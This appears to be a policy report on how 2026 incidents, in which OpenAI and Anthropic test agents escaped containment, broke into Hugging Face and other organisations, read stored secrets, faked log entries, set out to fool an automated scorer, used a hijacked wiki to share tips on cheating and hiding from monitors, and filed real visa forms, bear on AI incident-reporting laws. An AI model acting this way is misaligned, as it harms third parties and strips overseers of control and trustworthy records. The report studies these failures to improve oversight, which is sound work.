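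OpenAI's own alarm went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It concerned OpenAI's internal network, which the agents were still attacking. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, which it had already done. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI had taken nine days after the break-in on 11 July to identify its own models' involvement, and it told the public the next day, 21 July.

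OpenAI already had software that might have shortened the delay. It read the reasoning that models write down as they work and flagged signs of misbehaviour, but OpenAI had not turned it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but this estimate is for the system as it stood in August, after OpenAI had studied the attack. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, also reports that the written reasoning of OpenAI's next model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour. The same monitor may therefore catch less in newer models.

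OpenAI has also reversed the default that applied on 27 June. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI investigated with advisers that included the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

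OpenAI (2026) first said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and had attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it into accepting those answers. A developer that relied on the first explanation might have tried to prevent another attack by hiding the answers better, which would not have helped.

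The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote, relying heavily on AI to sort through them, and spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the model that led the attack, which OpenAI said it had locked away from its own researchers too.

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. These limits left out the warnings in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own network. The terms also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators therefore could not examine why the early warnings had failed to stop the work, which designers of a reporting system would most want to know.

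Some of the evidence was also unreliable, because agents had faked some entries in about 7% of the records. Every case the investigators found was a small test, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones. Laboratory investigators have to allow for staff altering a logbook, but AI investigators also have to allow for tampering by the system being contained.

Critics thought the arrangement was far from independent. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared it to investigating a plane crash in a few days with the wreckage already destroyed, according to Nolan. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that METR depended on OpenAI's goodwill for access. Wijk and colleagues partly concede this, writing that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI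 could also remove any non-public information from their report. But they describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming, and OpenAI extended a planned two-day visit when they pointed out gaps in the data. Both extra visits led them to revise the report substantially.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in August the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. A subpoena can compel OpenAI to hand over documents that METR could only request.

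### Other companies search their records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and suspended its cybersecurity tests the same day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. By 24 July it had found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July and on 30 July published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which urged other AI companies to make similar checks.

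The earliest case was from April, so Anthropic had the evidence for about three months before anyone noticed it. Once Anthropic had a reason to look, it found all three cases within two days. The Department of Defense was slower to learn from CDC's anthrax accident and didn't find its own similar mistake until the following year.

Meta later said that its models had also broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios. OpenAI described two further incidents at organisations that test its models. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. Irregular, a private testing partner, notified OpenAI of the other incident on 29 July.

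OpenAI disclosed more incidents as it searched its old records. In late July, it reported that its agents had used four outside accounts in the Hugging Face attack and a few more in other tests. By late September, it had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). It also said that agents had sent training and test data to outside services. Because these incidents came from a search of old records, the increase does not mean that the models were behaving worse in September. Incident reports rose similarly at American veterans' hospitals when staff began using a better reporting system.

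METR has proposed making such searches routine. Companies would log every incident in which an agent clearly violated its developers' intentions, and the most serious ones would get a deeper investigation, according to The Decoder. Aviation similarly separates logging incidents from investigating the serious ones in depth.

### The wiki episode that OpenAI did not disclose

On 4 September the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German website for programmers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents used it for about two months to swap advice on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Their activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses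 linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took to mean that staff had found out.

OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. According to Nolan, Reuters had quoted unnamed employees who said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it had learned of the posts. The volunteers who ran the site began deleting the posts in June. If OpenAI also knew by then, it missed another warning before the July attack.

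OpenAI said it had classified the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, because it affected the security of other companies' systems, and the wiki posts as a kind of misalignment it had already described. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting unexpected behaviour by models. Whether the public heard about the behaviour therefore depended on how OpenAI classified it, even though agents were exchanging tips on how to cheat in both cases. A good reporting system would cover the wiki posts precisely because the agents had done so little damage there.

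Six independent investigations soon found agents using more than 10 other websites for unauthorised messages. Reuters (2026), which reviewed the investigations, described the activity as closer to spam than to hacking. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) called the campaign more "sprawling and significant" than the company had disclosed. Representative Pat Ryan said he and a colleague had asked OpenAI in the summer whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer. OpenAI has since promised a framework for disclosing misalignment.

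### Anthropic's visa applications

On 9 October Anthropic described a less dramatic set of failures in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In one category, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It said it had notified the affected government agencies and briefed the White House.

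The *New York Times* named the agencies involved. Claude had filled out visa applications on the State Department's website and sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, according to Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026). *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents submitted 20 incomplete applications after practice versions of the site failed to load. Officials had not processed any of them when the problem came to light.

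Anthropic rated these cases as much less severe than its July ones, which seems right given the harm done. They are more worrying as a test of whether the company was noticing incidents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one visa application to May and the other 19 to August. The August applications came after Anthropic's July review, which had covered only cybersecurity tests. If the same fault caused all 20, noticing the May application could have allowed someone to prevent the rest.

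Anthropic disclosed these cases even though they had done little harm, whereas OpenAI had not disclosed the wiki. The White House's AI task force responded by telling AI companies to disclose unauthorised behaviour immediately. It called this "not optional", but that does not necessarily mean any law required it.

### OpenAI pauses some of its training

By 25 July, OpenAI had shut down the model that led the attack. In August it announced that it had paused some training of Astra for two weeks, and it kept a larger training run on hold. In an interview quoted by the AI blogger thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a journalist that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

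During the pause, OpenAI strengthened and tested the security of its research systems and moved staff to security and safety work. It also began requiring monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. The pause followed a break-in at another company, though, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would stop training for a smaller warning like the one in late May.

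### Did voluntary disclosure work?

Anthropic's July cases are the strongest evidence that AI developers were willing to disclose incidents. Two of the three organisations that Claude models breached had not noticed the intrusions, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet, but it published within a week of finding them. OpenAI's August report also contains unflattering facts that only OpenAI could have revealed, such as the decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

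But OpenAI had little choice but to admit to the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face had already reported it to the police and the public, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. The investigators might well have identified OpenAI without its help. The wiki posts became public only because outsiders found them.

The disclosures also depended on one another. Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's announcement, which came after a victim had detected the attack and published what it knew. If the agents had chosen a target that didn't notice the attack, as two of Anthropic's three did not, the alarm on 19 July would probably still have led OpenAI to the stolen credentials. OpenAI might then have told only the victim, which is more plausible given its silence about the wiki.

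In 2026, voluntary disclosure worked better after a break-in than for the smaller events that could have given warning of one. Outsiders can't make up for this by watching more closely. The researchers found the wiki posts because anyone could read the site, but the alert of 27 June was entirely inside OpenAI's network. The public would probably never have heard about it if the agents had gone no further.

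## What must AI developers report, and what do the rules miss?

OpenAI realised on 20 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. California officials concluded that the attack fell below the threshold of the state's AI incident reporting law. OpenAI did notify authorities in the European Union, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief. The main difference is that California's law covers most incidents only if they kill or injure someone, whereas the EU's code of practice also covers cyberattacks.

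Few governments require such reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found that only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025. China's rule requires companies to report illegal content, which has little to do with models escaping from tests. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), California's law has since inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

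### What each law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice adds details, including deadlines. Developers may follow the code or show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI signed the code in 2025, but Meta declined and so has not promised to meet the deadlines, though the Act still applies to it.

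The table compares the European rules with two American state laws. It draws on the AI Act, the code's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, AGORA's unofficial copy of *California SB 53* (2025), and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

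| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | Developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model has a connection to New York |
| What counts? | Serious incidents, which in the code include serious cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four kinds |
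| What is the deadline? | Two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks |
| Who receives the report? | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; urgent reports go to a suitable authority, such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; urgent reports as in California |
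| Is it confidential? | Officials must protect confidential information | Yes, it is exempt from public records requests | Yes, with a similar exemption |
| What is the largest fine? | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| What happens next? | The developer sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | The state reviews the report, may pass it to other agencies, and publishes an anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Much the same, with summaries from 2028; the new office may also require follow-up information |

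The figure of 10²⁶ operations measures how much computing a developer used to train the model. California encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents with smaller models.

California and New York can fine only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but these laws set no fine for failing to do so. For a company just above that threshold, California's maximum fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's fines are much larger, but the European Commission couldn't impose them until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

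The rules also differ in how much a report must explain. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that later finds the cause may amend its report but doesn't have to. Under the European code, the first report must describe the chain of events and the developer's response. The final report must include the root cause and any safeguards that failed.

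Neither system does much to help other developers learn from an incident. California's annual summary might help, but a detailed account could identify the company because there are so few frontier developers. The state must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity.

### Why California's law did not cover the attack

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

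- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

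OpenAI had lost control of its models, but the clause on loss of control did not apply because it covers only incidents "causing death or bodily injury", and the attack did not kill or injure anyone. An earlier summary on the California State Senate's website listed major cyberattacks and loss of model control as examples of what companies would report, without mentioning injury. Under that wording, OpenAI would have had to report the attack.

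The answer is less clear for the clause on deception, the only one that doesn't require harm. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test measured skill at breaking into software. Some agents faked entries in their own logs, and if they did so to mislead OpenAI, the exclusion may not apply.

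Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told lawmakers on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Wijk and colleagues published their evidence of the faked logs 16 days later. The office also told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

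Even with the evidence of faked logs, someone would have to decide whether the deception showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. About 700 agents had worked together to attack a company while their developer failed to stop them, which suggests that a much worse attack is possible. But the attack fell far short of killing 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't define how large an increase in risk must be to count as material, so reasonable officials could disagree.

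The developer is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies. If it decides that one doesn't, it files nothing, and the state may never see the facts it would need to disagree. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An absence of reports could mean that no qualifying incident had happened or that a company had withheld one.

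### What the European wording covers

The European code requires developers to report "a serious cybersecurity breach", including a cyberattack, within five days, even if no one is injured. It covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", so it can apply to models that are not yet on sale, as was the case for one of the models that attacked Hugging Face. A developer must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the breach.

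Article 3 of the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It doesn't mention cyberattacks, and under the code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails if the two conflict. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could still argue that copying private source code is not serious harm to property. OpenAI notified the authorities anyway, which left the question unsettled.

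Reporting deadlines made little difference in this case. If the clock had started on 20 July, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July, the European code's five-day deadline on 25 July, and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of these deadlines. The clock starts only when a developer learns of the incident or its model's involvement, so none of the deadlines would have shortened the nine days OpenAI took to identify its own models.

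The European code also did not require OpenAI to report the earlier warnings, including the alert of 27 June, when they happened. Developers have to include data on near misses only when they report a serious incident that seems related. The AI Office might therefore have learned about the alert, but only after the attack on Hugging Face.

Smaller incidents mostly fall outside these rules. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the agents' posts on the German wiki. They would also be hard to fit into the European categories, unless a regulator treated the takeover of a dormant website as a serious breach. Anthropic's 20 incomplete visa applications were not an obvious cyberattack and hurt nobody. Yet in both cases, agents acted outside the limits their developers had set.

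### Extending California's law to testing

California's lawmakers seem to have been thinking mainly about models already in use. The law's opening findings describe incident reporting as a way to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which compares frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research, also proposes a compulsory system for incidents after deployment. The break-in at Hugging Face, however, happened during testing.

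On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. Eighteen days later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

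That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack, because the agents got past the company's security and downloaded private code. It probably wouldn't cover the wiki posts or the visa applications, which revealed no confidential information. The alert of 27 June is harder to classify. The agents were still inside OpenAI's network, but their conduct "could" have led to a break-in elsewhere, as it soon did. A regulator would receive many early warnings or almost none, depending on how broadly it read "could".

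State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, which might have found weak monitoring before any agent exploited it. OpenAI and others opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In November 2026, Singer and colleagues still thought California needed to ensure that the government received enough information about serious incidents.

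### What the federal government has demanded

No federal law fills these gaps. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that companies may still have duties under general laws. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about safety. But a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test, with no breach and no loss to investors, may have no clear duty to disclose it.

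The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, demanded immediate disclosure in October because of Anthropic's visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force formally adopted its charter the following week (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

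This demand covers far more than California's law because it includes unauthorised agent behaviour that causes no harm, but it has much less legal force. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) calls the requirement mandatory but reports that the administration had not specified penalties or an enforcement process. The White House can't fine companies for failing to report without authority from Congress. Companies may still comply because they want federal contracts or fear stricter treatment later.

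The demand is also hard to apply to routine training and testing, because models often cheat there and cheating is arguably unauthorised behaviour. Officials would struggle to find the important cases if a developer reported every one immediately, but a developer that reported only the serious cases would again be choosing its own threshold.

Federal guidance also leaves that choice to companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that organisations track incidents and inform the people affected, but it is voluntary.

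Merken and Scarcella describe a bill in Congress that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Unlike most of SB 53, it would require reports even when no one had been injured. Under another proposal, the commerce secretary could ask companies for evidence that they were taking reasonable precautions. That evidence would show the government what safeguards companies had, but not necessarily when those safeguards failed.

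A federal reporting law could spare companies from following several sets of rules, because California and New York can both accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard in place of their own reporting requirement. New York would still require a copy of each report.

### Exchanges between companies

Frontier developers already have a private way to warn one another. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share certain safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants.

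They can exchange information about weaknesses in models or their safeguards, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate a model, and worrying abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously. Recipients may use it only for safety and security purposes. The Forum reports that the exchange has led to concrete improvements, but outsiders have little information with which to judge this. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how companies used the agreement unclear.

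None of these categories is specifically for a developer's own containment failures, though a report on a model's autonomy could describe one. The exchange had been running for more than a year when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in late May, but Anthropic began searching its own records only after OpenAI's public announcement in July. The exchange could hardly have helped sooner, because OpenAI's own leaders did not yet understand what the agents were doing.

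After the July attack, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, made a broader proposal. On 4 August it published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the draft's contributors. SAFE would collect confidential reports of security incidents and near misses, look for safeguards that keep failing, and recommend improvements. It might also publish tests that other companies could run on their own systems.

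Under the proposal described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report an AI system that accessed another organisation's systems without permission. They would also report breaches of confidential information, certain near misses, and cases where a system kept probing a real target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would send SAFE a first report within four business days, publish the basic facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their fixes within 90 days. A company would still have to report its model's attack on a real target if it had believed the target was a simulation.

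The draft's supporters cite NASA's aviation reporting system as their model, but SAFE lacks the safe harbour that pilots have, which legally protects those who report an incident within set conditions. SAFE is a private body, so it can't promise how a prosecutor or regulator will act. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, so developers have reason to worry about what they put in writing.

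SAFE would also offer less anonymity than the aviation system. Its members would keep prompts, records of agents' actions and details of the credentials they used, and sometimes publish an account of what happened. This evidence would help investigators, but also anyone suing the company. SAFE relies mainly on organisations to report, so an engineer, unlike a pilot, might need a manager's permission to report something alarming.

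Nvidia vice president Justin Boitano compared the software that surrounds an agent and records its actions to an aircraft's flight recorder. Flight recorders mainly help accident investigators, whereas NASA's system relies on voluntary reports. The comparison also fails if an agent can falsify its own records, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

### Choosing a reporting system

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They identified seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make. The table applies these choices to California's law and the SAFE draft.

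| Choice | Options | California's SB 53 | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the goal? | Learning about safety or holding someone accountable | Informing the government, with fines for failing to report | Learning |
| Who sends and receives reports? | Users, victims, workers, companies, outside groups or governments | Developers or the public report to the state | Members report to a private exchange |
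| What type of incident? | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security | Mainly security |
| How far must a risk have developed? | A hazard, exposure to it, a near miss or actual harm | Mostly actual harm | Actual harm and certain near misses |
| Is reporting compulsory? | Voluntary or required by law | Required by law | Voluntary to join |
| Who knows the reporter's identity? | Everyone, only the recipient, or nobody | The state and agencies it informs | SAFE at first; sometimes the public |
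| What follows a report? | Sharing, public disclosure, an audit or regulatory action | Review, possible referral and an annual summary | Analysis, recommendations and an update on fixes |

Wei and Heim found that one reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability well, because fear of punishment discourages reports. The FAA discovered this before it handed its programme to NASA. Wei and Heim suggest that AI might also need more than one system.

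Choosing who receives reports creates a similar conflict. A regulator can require action, but it may avoid asking for reports that would make its own supervision look poor. California has only partly separated collecting reports from punishing companies. Developers report to an emergency agency, but the attorney general can sue for a fine and may pass incident reports to other parts of government.

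Several kinds of people may need a way to report. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and state agencies contribute to the American pesticide reporting system because no one group sees all the harm. An AI developer can see its agents' logs, but only Hugging Face could see what those agents were doing on its servers. SB 53 lets members of the public report, but Hugging Face would not have known at first that the attack came from a frontier developer's test.

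Wei and Heim's distinction between safety and security also helps classify the attack, which OpenAI labeled inconsistently. They define AI safety as protecting people from an AI system, and AI security as protecting the system from people. By these definitions, the attack was a safety failure for OpenAI's models and a security failure for Hugging Face. Developers can usually share safety lessons widely, such as the finding that agents attack when stuck on a task. Details of an unpatched software flaw need more care because attackers could use them.

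The nine industries show which arrangements organisations have found practical, but not that copying one will reduce the number of AI accidents. Wei and Heim also chose industries with well-established reporting systems, so their comparison is less useful for understanding why some attempts to set up such systems fail.

### Would broader duties discourage companies from sharing?

The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies should have to report only clearly defined incidents, and should generally discuss near misses through voluntary exchanges. These exchanges depend on trust, and a company would probably share less about a worrying test if telling a competitor also obliged it to tell a regulator. A vague reporting duty would also produce inconsistent reports, since each company would interpret it differently.

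The Forum also warns that too many reports can hide the important ones. Anthropic found three serious cases when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs in July. If 1% of those runs had also contained minor rule-breaking (an invented figure), a duty to report all of it would have added about 1,400 reports to the three serious ones. Officials would need enough skilled staff to sort through them, which a reporting requirement doesn't provide.

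These are good reasons to define near misses carefully, but not to make all reporting of them voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes compulsory reports for specified incidents and voluntary reports for everything else, so a company that chose to share a minor problem would not automatically trigger a legal duty. The public could also report incidents, and a new independent agency would investigate significant ones.

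Aviation shows that mandatory and voluntary reporting can coexist. American aircraft operators must immediately notify accident investigators of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt. Pilots also send tens of thousands of voluntary reports to NASA each year. A list of incidents that AI developers must report might include an agent reaching the internet from a supposedly isolated test, taking administrator control of a company's systems, or disabling its monitoring. Developers would not have to report most ordinary cheating.

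The events of 2026 also weaken the claim that voluntary sharing will produce early warnings if governments don't interfere. The Forum published this claim on 12 May, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents first reached the internet. No broad American reporting duty discouraged OpenAI from sharing what its staff saw, but the warning didn't even reach the company's own leaders. A legal duty would not have guaranteed a better response, but it would at least have made someone responsible for deciding whether the event was reportable.

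### GovAI's proposals

GovAI's September brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends seven changes to American state laws and the EU's rules. Developers would have to report near misses and incidents that their models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, as well as after release. These changes would address the largest gap in SB 53, provided that lawmakers also removed the requirement for death or injury. California already receives summaries of large developers' assessments of the risks from internal use, usually every three months, but these are a poor substitute for reports of actual incidents.

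Serious incidents and near misses would also require an independent investigation. An investigator with legal powers could set the scope and demand documents, which the researchers OpenAI invited could not do. Lawmakers would still have to decide which near misses are serious enough to justify the cost.

GovAI wants more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action. Better identification might have helped Hugging Face contact OpenAI on the first day instead of announcing an attack by an unknown agent. But agents can use stolen accounts, as OpenAI's did, so a label that an agent could remove would not be enough. Developers might need to keep their own records of outgoing connections where their agents can't reach them.

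The brief also calls for rules on which data developers must preserve. The European code already requires companies to keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years. That requirement may not help with a near miss if the company deletes its logs before recognizing that the event was important. Anthropic was able to discover its April break-in three months later, in July, because it still had the records. Storing every action of thousands of agents would be expensive and could expose private data, so a rule would need to specify which records to keep and for how long.

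GovAI recommends testing safe harbours on a small scale to encourage early and candid reports. Protection for a promptly reported near miss might have made OpenAI more willing to disclose the alert of 27 June. But the same protection for the attack on Hugging Face could leave the victim without a remedy and let a company avoid responsibility for ignoring earlier alarms. The EU offers weaker protection. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm isn't sure this will hold in practice.

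A safe harbour for companies would not necessarily protect their staff. SB 53 gives some protection to employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. They may tell the authorities about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. An engineer in another team who notices a small containment failure may not be protected.

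GovAI's last recommendation is to require developers to plan how they will fix a failure, show that they have made the changes, and share the lessons with the industry. If a regulator had asked OpenAI only for a plan in early July, it would have learned that the company had rebuilt its crashed software store. If the regulator had also asked for evidence that the agents could no longer escape, it would have had a reason to keep the test closed.

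## Could committees like those that review laboratory experiments review AI work?

A biosafety committee reviews an experiment before it starts, when members can still change the plan or refuse it, whereas incident reports come after something has gone wrong. An AI developer with a similar committee would need approval from people outside the testing team before running a hacking test like OpenAI's.

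### How biologists came to review one another's experiments

In 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to some recombinant DNA experiments, and NIH formed a committee to advise it on the subject. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, California, to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match precautions to each experiment's estimated risk and to postpone the most dangerous experiments. NIH's advisers published guidelines the following year. As Resnik describes, these required NIH-funded institutions to set up institutional biosafety committees (IBCs).

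In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents, most with no background in biology, to review it. The panel heard both sides for several months, then recommended allowing the work with a few precautions beyond NIH's. Its members could follow the arguments well enough to set conditions, although the case doesn't show whether those extra conditions prevented any harm.

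Besides its two outside members, an IBC needs people who together know enough to judge the work. If the institution runs a high-containment laboratory, its biosafety officer must also sit on the committee. Members may not vote on projects in which they take part or have a financial interest. The committee sets the containment level, checks the rooms, procedures and training, and periodically reviews continuing work. It can approve a plan, ask for changes or reject it.

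NIH does not ask committees to approve everything. Its guidelines sort experiments roughly as follows.

| Experiment | Who must agree, and when |
|---|---|
| Giving a microbe drug resistance that it doesn't acquire naturally, if this could make a disease harder to control | NIH's director and the IBC, before the work starts |
| Cloning genes for the deadliest toxins | NIH staff and the IBC, before the work starts |
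| Putting altered genetic material into a person | The IBC, before the first participant enrols |
| Altering most disease-causing microbes | The IBC, before the work starts |
| Some lower-risk work, such as experiments on many altered plants | Nobody in advance, but the IBC must receive notice when the work starts |
| Routine work with harmless laboratory strains | Nobody |

The SARS team in the earlier example therefore needs its committee's approval before adding the gene that makes infected cells glow. A team that grew an unaltered virus in rising doses of a drug would add no genetic material, so NIH's guidelines would not apply, even though the virus might become more dangerous. Resnik notes that most committees review other hazardous work anyway. NIH's August 2026 proposal would require such review.

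NIH can enforce its guidelines, which are not law, by suspending or ending an institution's funding. If a university accepts any NIH money for recombinant DNA research, all of its recombinant DNA projects must comply, including those funded by companies. A professor with private funding therefore can't avoid the committee without putting colleagues' grants at risk.

### Other committees ask different questions

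Universities also have institutional review boards, which protect the people who take part in research. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. If researchers asked 100 volunteers to plan a cyberattack with a chatbot's help, the board would check that the volunteers had consented and that their privacy was protected, but not whether the published results might help a criminal.

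Reviewers of "dual-use" research look for work whose results someone could misuse, and they can disagree with reviewers who look for accident risks. A team that made a vaccine-resistant virus in a perfectly sealed room could satisfy the accident reviewers, but publishing the method could help someone misuse it. Testing an AI model's hacking ability raises both concerns, since the model might escape and the results might show attackers what it can do. This testing involves no human subjects, so the most familiar kind of university ethics review would not cover it.

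### What is known about how well biosafety committees work

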